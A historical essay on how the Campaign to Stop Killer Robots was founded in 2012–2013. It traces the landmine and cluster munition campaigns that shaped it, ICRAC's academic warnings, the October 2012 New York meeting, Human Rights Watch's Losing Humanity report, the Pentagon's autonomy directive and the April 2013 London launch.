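# The founding of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2012–2013, and its first leaders

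## The landmine and cluster munition campaigns and the people who ran them

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Seven NGOs founded it in New York in October 2012, at a gathering held on the twentieth anniversary of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), and launched it in London in April 2013. Several of its first leaders had worked for years on the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, and they built the new campaign much as they had built the earlier ones.

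A fully autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Jody Williams, who coordinated the landmine campaign, explained how this differs from a remotely piloted drone in a Democracy Now! interview, *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. A drone can fly thousands of miles by itself, but a person at a base still watches a screen, decides who the target is and presses the button that releases the missile. If the machine chose the target instead, the drone would be a killer robot. The founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a preemptive ban, which states would agree before anyone fielded the weapon. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman 2018) records remarks in which Mary Wareham, the campaign's first coordinator, later described the plan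 as "a coordinated campaign with one voice and one goal". Humanitarian disarmament is the usual name for work to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, with NGOs working beside willing governments.

Governments discuss weapons of this sort mainly under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* (2010) lists the first three protocols, which covered non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. Members decide by consensus. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains that every nation present must accept a protocol before the meeting can adopt it. A single state can therefore block a protocol. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns both began by lobbying in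 the CCW, but both treaties came from talks outside it.

### From a handful of NGOs to a treaty

The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and a German partner hired Williams around the end of 1991 to build a political coalition against landmines, which then consisted of only the two organisations and her. By October 1992 it had six member organisations, including Human Rights Watch, the French group Handicap International and the Mines Advisory Group, a British mine-clearance charity. In 1993, the year of the first NGO conference on landmines in London, the six became a formal steering committee and recognised Williams as coordinator, according to the history on the Nobel Prize website, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*.

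The campaign had very little other structure. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, counted the lack of a secretariat or central office as a strength, because member groups could not leave the work to a headquarters. They met to agree on a plan, and then each did the part that suited it. Williams kept them together with faxes, phone calls and a lot of travel, and email took over fully only in 1996. By 1999 the campaign had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

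Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode and lie on the ground much as mines do. In April 2003 a group of NGOs met on the margins of a conference at Dublin Castle and decided to campaign on cluster munitions together. John Borrie, a former New Zealand disarmament diplomat, tells the story in *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history published by the UN. The ICBL was the obvious home for the issue, but Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, who both helped steer it, feared that a second weapon would split its attention and money. So about ten NGOs set up a separate body, the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC). More than eighty had joined by the launch in The Hague on 13 November 2003, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report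 2004*. The CMC had a name and a logo but no coordinator or staff.

From the beginning, the ICBL demanded an end to the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, plus money for clearance and for victims. This was well ahead of mainstream opinion. Until 1994, even the International Committee of the Red Cross asked only that mines be designed to self-destruct after a time.

The cluster munition case fits the model less neatly. The CMC first called for a moratorium until the weapon's humanitarian problems were solved, and some of its most experienced members, including Human Rights Watch, were not prepared to go further. A working group even considered a list of "worst culprits" among submunitions. Rae McGrath, who had founded the Mines Advisory Group, argued in October 2004 that this was a mistake. McGrath wrote that better fuses would not help the people underneath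 when the weapon was used, and that campaigners had no reason to endorse a technical fix they couldn't check. According to Borrie, the steering committee kept its position at the time. The total ban came later, after some years of argument inside the coalition.

Evidence from the field did much to persuade governments in both campaigns. Robin Coupland, a British surgeon who treated mine casualties for the International Committee of the Red Cross, classified the wounds and established that these patients needed longer hospital stays, more operations and more blood than people with other war injuries. A panel of former soldiers then reviewed 26 conflicts and concluded that the humanitarian cost of the mines far exceeded their military benefit. Few governments had comparable evidence. At the Harvard conference, which Docherty and colleagues wrote up, Goose said, "We knew more than they did,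 and governments believed they could trust us."

The decisive evidence on cluster munitions came from south Lebanon, where Israel fired some four million submunitions in the summer of 2006. The UN first estimated that up to a million were left unexploded, and later put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Landmine Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* gives both estimates and also describes the case of the M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device and a claimed reliability of 99%. Several governments wanted to exempt weapons of this type from the planned treaty. Norwegian People's Aid, a Norwegian military research institute and a British bomb-disposal expert examined how the M85 had performed in tests and in Lebanon, and presented their results to the governments negotiating the treaty in December 2007. Human Rights Watch cites a failure rate of 10% from their study.

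NGOs cannot write treaties, so they also needed governments. In the spring of 1996 the ICBL began meeting in Geneva with states that said they favoured a ban. Williams recalled that some campaigners worried the diplomats would take over the effort and weaken it. Instead, Canada, Norway, South Africa, Austria and seven other states formed a core group. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had backed a worldwide ban in February 1994, and parts of the UN were also moving towards supporting one. A decade later Norway formed a similar group on cluster munitions with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, while the UN Development Programme helped poorer countries take part in the meetings.

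### Leaving the consensus room

The most distinctive step was taking the negotiations outside the CCW. By May 1996 more than 40 states supported a total ban on antipersonnel mines, but the CCW's review conference ended that month with only weak restrictions, some of which states could put off for nine years. In October Canada invited the pro-ban governments to Ottawa. Fifty came and pledged their support, and 24 observers also attended. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the governments to negotiate a treaty and return to sign it by December 1997. By Williams's account, the challenge horrified even the committed governments, but they met it, and the negotiations became known as the Ottawa process.

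Delegations from 85 states met in Oslo in September 1997 to settle the treaty text, with NGOs in the room and no consensus rule. The United States asked for exceptions, chiefly for its minefields in Korea and for explosive devices that protected its anti-tank mines. Under the CCW's consensus rule it could have held out for them, but in Oslo it found little support and withdrew its proposals on 18 September. The other states adopted the treaty, and more than 120 countries signed it in December. Luck also played some part. Borrie points to the changes of government in Britain and France that year, which brought in ministers willing to overrule their officials.

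The cluster munition talks broke down on 17 November 2006. Twenty-six states had asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate, but the United States, Russia and others opposed it. Goose (2006) told reporters in *Opening Remarks at Cluster Munition Coalition Press Conference, CCW Third Review Conference* that on most issues the meeting had "lived down to our low expectations". Norway announced the same day that it would start its own talks, the Oslo process. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments that came to Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. By December 2007, 138 governments were attending the talks.

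The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. The draft treaty already banned the whole category of weapon, and changing it required the support of two-thirds of the participating states. Although nobody ever called a vote, the rule meant that a government seeking a loophole had to find dozens of allies, whereas under consensus a single objector can block a ban. Britain, France and Germany, which had pressed for exemptions or a transition period, dropped most of their demands, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May. The campaigners lost one argument, over a late article that allows members to take part in joint operations with countries that still use the weapon.

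Leaving also had a drawback, because the biggest military powers stayed out. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia kept away from the 1997 Oslo negotiations, and the United States did not sign the resulting treaty. Russia and Georgia both used cluster munitions in their war of August 2008, less than three months after states adopted the cluster munition ban in Dublin.

Once they had a treaty, the campaigners checked whether governments kept to it. Williams says the ICBL handed out its plan for the following year while the 1997 negotiations were still winding up, so that nobody would expect it to disband. In 1998 it created Landmine Monitor, a network of researchers who report on each country's record. The first Cluster Munition Monitor followed in 2010, three months after the cluster munition convention entered into force. By then, Common Dreams (2010) reported, seven states had finished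 destroying their stockpiles, a total of 13.8 million submunitions. The campaigners also opposed a weaker protocol, negotiated by CCW members in November 2011, that would have expressly permitted some cluster munitions. The CMC, chaired by Goose, urged governments to reject it in a statement that the British NGO Article 36 posted as *Global public outcry at US plans to allow use of cluster bombs* (2011), and the protocol failed.

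### Blinding lasers, a ban before use

Mines and cluster munitions had been killing people for decades before anyone banned them. The precedent for banning a weapon that nobody had yet fielded was the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Vienna in the autumn of 1995, adopted this protocol but could not agree on mines.

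It differs from the other two treaties in ways that matter for killer robots. States agreed it by consensus inside the CCW, with the major powers taking part, so there was no walkout and no separate process. There was also no large group of victims to point to. In a message to the same conference, the UN secretary-general said that landmines killed or wounded more than 20,000 people a year, according to Green Left's *NGOs continue anti land mine campaign* (1995). Nobody could offer a similar figure for lasers, so the argument had to rest on what the weapon would do if armies got hold of it.

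The protocol is also narrow, since it does not cover production, stockpiling, or lasers with other military purposes that blind someone incidentally. Consensus can therefore produce a preemptive ban, but giving up one specific kind of laser was a much smaller sacrifice for most armies than giving up the mines they already stockpiled.

### The people

A photograph from Oslo in September 1997 shows Williams, Goose and Wareham working together on responses to the draft mine treaty. All three were in the killer robots campaign fifteen years later.

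Williams coordinated the ICBL until February 1998, according to the Skoll Foundation, and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. She stayed on as one of its ambassadors. In September 2000 she attended the expert meeting in Nyon, Switzerland, that first moved cluster munitions up the CCW's agenda, and scolded the government delegates over how little the CCW had done about mines.

Goose had been a congressional staffer and a defence researcher before joining Human Rights Watch in 1993. He became chair of the ICBL in 1997 and ran Human Rights Watch's arms division from 2002. According to his Human Rights Watch staff profile, *Stephen Goose*, he was also "centrally involved" in the 1995 protocol that set the laser precedent. He began at the CMC as co-chair and delivered the coalition's verdict on the final text in Dublin.

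Wareham, a New Zealander, worked as a researcher at her country's parliament before joining the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation in 1996, where she helped Williams coordinate the ICBL. At Human Rights Watch from 1998 to 2006, she set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor. She then spent two years as advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand, where she worked on the cluster munition treaty, according to her Human Rights Watch profile, *Mary Wareham*. In 2008, Wareham, Williams and Stephen Goose published a book together, *Banning Landmines*.

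Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes became involved later, through work on cluster munitions. New Zealand's disarmament mission in Geneva hired Nash in 2000, when he was 21, largely because he spoke French. He moved to Ottawa and in 2003 began working part-time for Mines Action Canada, where Hannon was director. Hannon read out the CMC's first statement to the CCW in November 2003 because there was no staff member to do it. Mines Action Canada also had the money, which other groups lacked, to let Nash run the coalition from its office.

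Moyes had worked in Cambodia and Sri Lanka for the Mines Advisory Group before joining Landmine Action, a British NGO, as a policy researcher in 2004. He and Nash got to know each other by phone and email while compiling a survey of unexploded weapons, and over the next two years they worked out much of the coalition's thinking. Moyes persuaded his organisation to go beyond a moratorium, arguing that nobody should trust manufacturers' claimed failure rates. By December 2009 he was co-chair of the CMC (Disarmament Insight, 2009). Nash remained its coordinator until 31 January 2011, when he left to start an initiative against the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities (Cluster Munition Coalition, *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator*, 2011).

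## From academic warnings to the New York meeting of October 2012

While the landmine and cluster munition campaigners were busy with their own treaties, the people warning about armed robots were mostly academics. The most visible was Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who began raising the subject in the press in 2007. In October 2010 a writer at The Register, a British technology news site, scoffed that "nobody serious has paid Sharkey and his robofear concerns any attention". That was roughly true of the big NGOs. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist who studies why campaigners take up some causes and not others, says in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that these NGOs had virtually ignored the early calls for a ban.

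### ICRAC and the Berlin statement

In September 2009 Sharkey and three other academics met in Sheffield, one of them taking part electronically, after reading one another's papers. Jürgen Altmann was a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund, Peter Asaro a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, and Robert Sparrow an ethicist at Monash University in Australia. According to *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), weapons able to choose their own targets had appeared in the plans of all the US forces since the early 2000s. Governments had not yet discussed the ethical and humanitarian problems with one another, and the four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to press them to do so.

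ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) lists five subjects for that discussion. One is a ban on armed autonomous machines, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The other four are the danger that unmanned weapons will make wars easier to start, limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled systems, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned systems, and a ban on robotic weapons in space. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots later took up only the ban on armed autonomous machines.

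A year later ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin. According to the funder's page, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots*, it ran from 20 to 22 September 2010, and the organisers planned to invite most of the scholars who had written on the ethics, law or security risks of unmanned vehicles. They also wanted some people from military research and planning, the International Committee of the Red Cross, a few politicians and a few NGOs. (ICRAC's website dates the resulting statement to October, but the blog Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) printed an extract on 25 September.)

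The Berlin statement went further than the Sheffield one, calling for a treaty regime that would prohibit autonomous weapons and restrict the range, payload, number and endurance of remotely operated ones. It also required at least one human being to be personally responsible for any decision to use force. It allowed exceptions where armies had long used automation or where people needed it to protect them from an immediate threat. A majority of the participants voted for the text and 21 signed it. Others disagreed with the wording, the ethics or the political strategy, and some could not sign because of the institutions they worked for.

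### The first NGOs

According to the academics, Richard Moyes was among the first campaigners to contact them and discussed their concerns with other NGOs. Several of the future founders then published on the subject in 2011 and early 2012, although they did not all ask for the same thing.

In May 2011, IKV Pax Christi, the Dutch peace organisation now called PAX, published *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* (Oudes and Zwijnenburg, 2011), a report on drones and military robots. It was mainly about remotely piloted aircraft, which Israel, the United States and Britain were already using to attack people on the ground. Oudes and Zwijnenburg had some contact with the ICRAC circle. They thanked Lambèr Royakkers, a Dutch academic who had signed the Berlin statement, and listed the statement in their bibliography.

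In their section on autonomous systems, Oudes and Zwijnenburg asked who would answer for a civilian's death if no person had chosen the target. It might be the manufacturer or the programmer, or it might be unclear which of them was responsible. They also doubted that software could handle the decisions soldiers face, such as whether to fire at an anti-aircraft gun on the roof of a school. But they found many cases hard to judge. They accepted that the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun, which shoots down incoming projectiles automatically because people are too slow to do it, kept sailors safer. But a weapon of this general type had killed nine people and wounded 14 when South African soldiers tested it in 2007. Oudes and Zwijnenburg concluded that humans must stay in control of decisions in war. They did not call for a ban, but asked for a public debate before the Netherlands decided whether to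 buy armed robots.

In spring 2011, Jody Williams called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in a journal article, *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011). The article is mostly about the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which she considered illegal. Near the end she turned to weapons with nobody "in the loop", meaning no person involved in operating them. An ethics professor at the US Naval Academy had told Congress that unmanned systems required better-informed and better-monitored decision makers. Williams thought this was not enough for fully autonomous weapons and wrote that "Such weapons should be banned outright." She wanted the ban in place before the weapons reached the world market and set off an arms race. She also complained that arms companies had too much say in what the US military bought. She wrote very little about how a ban would work or exactly what it would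 cover.

In March 2012 (April, according to Carpenter), Article 36, the small British group where Moyes and Thomas Nash now worked, became the first NGO to call publicly for an international ban. The group is named after an article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that calls for scrutiny of new weapons. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes began with how a landmine works. A mine explodes in response to a signal, the pressure of a foot. An autonomous weapon also fires in response to a signal, perhaps a shape on an infrared sensor. The robot may be mobile and its sensor far more complex, but in both cases no person decides to attack whoever set the weapon off, which they called "killing by machine".

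Comparing killer robots to mines let Bolton and colleagues extend the moral case against mines to a weapon that had no victims yet. But if mines are wrong because they respond automatically, then anti-vehicle mines, which are still legal, are wrong too. They accepted this and wanted one red line for everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most advanced robots. They were less sure about missile defence, which they said might need separate consideration.

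A bigger difficulty is that sensors improve. Much of the objection to mines is that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, and that objection would not apply to a robot that could. For this case, Bolton and colleagues also argued that telling soldiers from civilians is a job for human beings, even if they sometimes do it badly. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious*, written after the campaign had formed, warned against tying the case too tightly to claims about what robots will or won't be able to do. Avoiding such claims makes the argument harder to refute with better technology, but it will not persuade a government that cares only about how many civilians die.

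### Why Human Rights Watch came late

Human Rights Watch had led the work on mines and cluster munitions, but it did not publish a call for a ban on autonomous weapons until November 2012. Years later, Mary Wareham told Collective 20, a group of political writers, that the Arms Division had autonomous weapons on its list of concerns but lacked the money and time to work on them. By 2011, she said, the staff were watching developments "with growing horror" and felt they had to act.

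The dates fit this fairly well. The fight over the weak cluster munition protocol ended in November 2011. In February 2012, according to Altmann and colleagues, Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC to discuss how autonomous weapons related to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Wareham moved from New Zealand to the United States that year.

Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. As Oudes and Zwijnenburg noticed, Human Rights Watch did not object to drones in principle when it investigated Israeli drone strikes in Gaza a few years earlier. It discussed at length their advantages over jets and helicopters, and criticised the Israeli army for failing to use those advantages. An organisation that judges weapons by their effects on civilians has less evidence to judge a weapon nobody has used, which might be why Human Rights Watch's first question to ICRAC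 was a legal one.

### The meeting of 19 October

Human Rights Watch called the meeting that founded the campaign. In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham recalls that the group invited "a dozen activists from a handful of non-governmental organizations" to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence and other new technology. They met in New York on 19 October 2012, a date given in Mines Action Canada's launch release, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

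The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists the seven organisations as Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. ICRAC's founders omit Mines Action Canada from their own account, apparently by mistake.

The representatives met to discuss whether a joint effort was possible, and they agreed to start one under the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", with themselves as its steering committee. ICRAC's founders describe the goal as a new treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Wareham writes that the group also agreed to establish the principle of human control over the use of force. She wrote this when she stepped down as coordinator in 2021, by which time nearly 100 countries had acknowledged the importance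 of such control. A statement she delivered at the UN for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives only the preemptive ban as the purpose of the same decision. The founders clearly cared about human control in 2012, but it may have become a separate aim only later.

The published accounts don't list the people in the room or record who proposed the name, how the group settled on Wareham as coordinator, who was going to pay, or whether anyone argued for less than a total ban. The last omission is a pity, because there was plenty to argue about. The Cluster Munition Coalition had begun by asking only for a moratorium, the Berlin statement allowed exceptions, and PAX had so far asked only for a debate.

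Wareham remembers the new campaign as having no allies, money, staff or website. But many of those at the meeting had campaigned together before, according to Article 36.

### What the seven brought, and the two that followed

Human Rights Watch brought researchers, lawyers and a coordinator, and was about to publish *Losing Humanity*, its report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Article 36 had far fewer people, but it had already written a case for a ban, and Nash and Moyes could follow British policy closely from London. Mines Action Canada was a coalition of more than 35 Canadian organisations working on development, health, labour and human rights as well as mines. Its director, Paul Hannon, said at the launch that the lesson of the mine campaign was not to wait for a global crisis before acting.

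PAX worked with local partners in conflict areas, some of whom had told it how much the sound of drones frightened civilians. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams and five other women laureates set up in 2006, offered the prestige of the Peace Prize and a speaker journalists already knew.

ICRAC supplied technical knowledge that the other founders mostly lacked. Besides Sharkey, it had Asaro, who had worked on neural networks and robot vision, and Altmann, who had studied how to verify that states keep to disarmament agreements. Moyes had also linked it to Article 36 well before the meeting.

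Pugwash is the least obvious member. It brings scientists into disarmament debates, for which it favours what it calls "dialogue across divides", and it works mainly against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The launch release describes Pugwash's goals at some length without mentioning robots, but Pugwash could help the campaign reach scientists who would have ignored an appeal from a human rights group.

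The campaign says two more organisations joined its steering committee "not long after" the October meeting, but gives no date. The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, which had played a central role in persuading the Japanese government to join the mine treaty, was the only one of the committee's nine members based in Asia. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, founded in 1915, calls itself the world's oldest women's peace organisation. By 2018 its disarmament team, Reaching Critical Will, was leading its work on killer robots, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018).

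### The larger summit

The founding meeting is easy to confuse with the Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit, which Human Rights Watch convened in New York over the following two days, 20 and 21 October. About 90 people came to this anniversary event, from groups working on mines, cluster munitions, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, depleted uranium, explosive weapons and the arms trade. Article 36's *Campaigners meet to discuss disarmament as humanitarian action* lists all seven founders of the new campaign among the participants, along with the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, but not the Japanese association.

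The summit did not found the campaign. The Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns Summit's *Communiqué* (2012) is about how states should make disarmament law and does not mention autonomous weapons. The signatories wrote that achievements in this field "are rarely the product of consensus decision making" and come instead from the will of an overwhelming majority. They complained about negotiations in which the few states that want the least can block everyone else, and urged governments to accept that majorities get better results. On 22 October, a small delegation handed the text, which had 31 signatories, to Angela Kane, the UN's high representative for disarmament, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2012).

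The word "rarely" was accurate, because the blinding lasers protocol, the nearest precedent for what the seven founders had just decided to attempt, was itself agreed by consensus. In its press release about the summit, Human Rights Watch named stopping killer robots as one of its own priorities, nearly four weeks before it published *Losing Humanity*.

### Did the others wait for Human Rights Watch?

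Wareham's account explains why Human Rights Watch was slow, and Carpenter has a theory about why that held everyone else up. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, compared two banned weapons, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that campaigners had largely passed over, depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. In the abstract, which also appeared in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter argues that a few highly connected organisations, which political scientists call gatekeepers, have an outsized say in whether a problem becomes a cause, and smaller ones follow them. Neither governments nor the people who first raise the problem settle the matter, on this account.

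On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Carpenter wrote on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that the two most important gatekeepers for weapons were Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and that their joining a campaign was the best single predictor of its prominence. The Red Cross had shown interest in autonomous weapons but had not called for a ban. In September 2011 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, even doubted that such weapons would end accountability, since somebody always has to switch the robot on, according to its *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL*.

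Carpenter's later account of the campaign suits the theory but gets the dates wrong. Carpenter wrote that nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee "within a month" of Human Rights Watch publishing its report. *Losing Humanity* appeared on 19 November, but seven of the nine, including Human Rights Watch itself, had already agreed on 19 October to form the committee. At most, the Japanese association and the Women's International League could have joined because of the report. Carpenter also has ICRAC campaigning since 2004, five years before it existed, though individual scholars had called for a ban by then.

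The theory partly works if the decisive step was the invitation rather than the report. ICRAC had existed for three years, and Article 36 had called for a ban seven months earlier, yet no coalition formed until Human Rights Watch brought people together. Mines Action Canada and Pugwash fit this version best, because there is little sign that either was working on the subject before October 2012.

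It fits the other four less well. ICRAC, PAX, Williams and Article 36 had all taken public positions before Human Rights Watch did, so they had not needed its approval to take up the issue. Human Rights Watch gave them a meeting, a coordinator and some staff time, which another organisation with enough money might also have provided. We can't tell from a single case whether its place in the network was decisive or just its resources.

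It is unclear who persuaded Human Rights Watch. ICRAC's founders say that Moyes took their concerns to other NGOs and that Human Rights Watch got in touch, but they do not say that one led to the other. Moyes and Steve Goose had, however, both helped to lead the Cluster Munition Coalition. In *Networks in Arms*, Carpenter suggested that Article 36 might be able to start campaigns on neglected weapons because it sat between the single-weapon coalitions and the wider network of humanitarian groups. If that happened here, a small but well-connected organisation had at least some influence over what Human Rights Watch, the gatekeeper, did.

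## The report, the London launch and who led what

*Losing Humanity* came out on 19 November 2012, a month after the New York meeting. Its author was Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who worked for both Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

Docherty sorted weapons by what a person does in each attack. A weapon with a human "in the loop", such as an armed drone, needs a person's command before it selects a target and fires. A weapon with a human "on the loop" selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) explains that the proposed ban would cover out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons whose operators have too little control to matter.

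The ban would not cover systems such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. Human Rights Watch classed these as automatic rather than autonomous, borrowing Noel Sharkey's description of machines that follow a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. The exemption was also practical, because several armed forces already used such systems and a ban that included them would not have been preemptive.

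Much of the argument was about the laws of war, which require soldiers to tell civilians from combatants and forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Docherty concluded that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet these rules on most modern battlefields. Sharkey said in a clip on Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, broadcast the day after publication, that no robot could tell a little girl pointing an ice cream at it from someone pointing a rifle.

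Docherty also argued that if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, it would be unclear who was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that this would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Two other arguments, which did not depend on the law, were that robots lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that a dictator could send them against his own people without fearing a mutiny.

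The report got the attention of military lawyers. In *Out of the loop*, Michael Schmitt and Thurnher called it a "scathing critique" that had started an important debate. Schmitt ran the international law department at the US Naval War College.

Jody Williams told Democracy Now! that she and others were "already working" to create a steering committee for a campaign like the one against landmines. The founders had agreed on the committee a month earlier but did not launch the campaign publicly until April.

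### The Pentagon's directive

On 21 November, two days after *Losing Humanity*, the US Department of Defense issued the first public policy of any country on these weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It let three kinds of weapon go through the ordinary approval process:

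- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that an operator has selected, could use lethal force. An unmanned one that lost contact with its operator must not pick new targets.
- Weapons that select targets under human supervision could defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets.
- Other autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal means, such as some forms of electronic attack, and only against equipment.

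Anything else, including a robot that selects and kills people, needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development and again before fielding. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive most of the conditions for that approval, though not the legal review. The directive allowed sales abroad. It did not bind the CIA, which ran many of the drone strikes. It would expire after ten years unless the department renewed it within five.

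Human Rights Watch called this a positive step and "in effect" a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. But in a Human Rights Watch statement (2013) a week before the London launch, Steve Goose said the policy "clearly leaves the door open to future acquisition and use". His colleagues also asked what an "appropriate" level of judgement was, and whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet it.

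ICRAC's members were harsher. Mark Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban. In ICRAC's *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*, Sharkey thought it "gave clearance" for developing the weapons. Mary Wareham later took a similar view, telling Collective 20 that the directive "curbs use but it green-lights development" and that people had misinterpreted it ever since.

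The directive's text supports them more than it supports the word "moratorium". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* describes a rule that a human must always be "in-the-loop" when the military uses lethal force. The directive's policy section contains no such rule. It calls for appropriate judgement and sets out how officials can approve weapons outside the three permitted uses. But in *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones*, a defence official named Ochmanek said no programme then under way would create an autonomous weapon. The generous reading of the directive as a moratorium was also useful, because Goose could ask every other country to adopt one too.

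The directive was probably not a reply to *Losing Humanity*. Two days is very little time for the Pentagon to write a policy, and Wareham said her colleagues had "some inkling" that one was coming. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive's core was "unchanged" when the Pentagon reissued it on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it still did not apply to the CIA.

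Article 36 similarly criticised British policy as vague. A minister had promised parliament in March 2013 that weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. A person would need to have enough information about the target and its surroundings, take a positive action to start the attack, and answer for the result. This was more precise than anything in the American directive, though it didn't specify how much information is enough.

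### Recruiting before the launch

Human Rights Watch also approached people outside the disarmament world. In February 2013 Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, received an email he later called "puzzling", asking him to support a new campaign. He was a natural choice because he sat on one of the organisation's committees in California and had worked for more than a decade on verifying the nuclear test ban treaty. The email said that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns, and argued that machines would lack human compassion.

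Russell suggested starting with a professional rule for his own field, which would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms "that can decide to kill humans". He went on to become one of the best-known advocates of a ban, but came to think the emphasis on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake. In his view it distracted people from how cheap weapons in very large numbers would change war itself. (His account has the toy-gun example growing out of a UN report of 2013, but *Losing Humanity* came first.)

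Amnesty International also joined the campaign. At the London conference in April, its head of arms control, Brian Wood, thanked "everyone who pursued Amnesty" to join.

### The conference of 22 April

The day before the launch, the steering committee held a conference for NGOs at Amnesty's building in London. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, counted about 65 people from 30 groups, most of them British. The campaign's launch statement gives the figures as 60 people from 33 NGOs. Thirteen of the groups had joined the campaign. Eight of these sat on the steering committee, and the other five were Amnesty, Handicap International, the American peace group CODEPINK, Facing Finance from Germany and an Egyptian group called Protection. Those that had not joined included Oxfam and Save the Children UK.

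Williams opened by recalling the first landmine conference, held in London twenty years earlier. She said people had called a mine ban impossible, just as they were now calling killer robots inevitable. Sharkey said that his years of warning the public had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". He also warned of a danger that gets less attention than the risk to civilians. If two sides field swarms running secret software, nobody can predict how the programs will interact, and the swarms might start a conflict that neither side intended.

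Participants then split into workshops, with the morning workshops covering the reasons for a ban and the afternoon ones covering how to achieve it. The steering committee would use the results to write a work plan, on the understanding that "silence is consent".

The founders had chosen the name in October, and most people in the communications workshop were happy with it. They found it powerful and confrontational, and preferred "stop" to "ban". But Wood called the coalition the Campaign to Ban Killer Robots, as did Article 36's press notice, *Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Launch in London* (2013). Some thought the logo was boring, but Wareham said it would stay.

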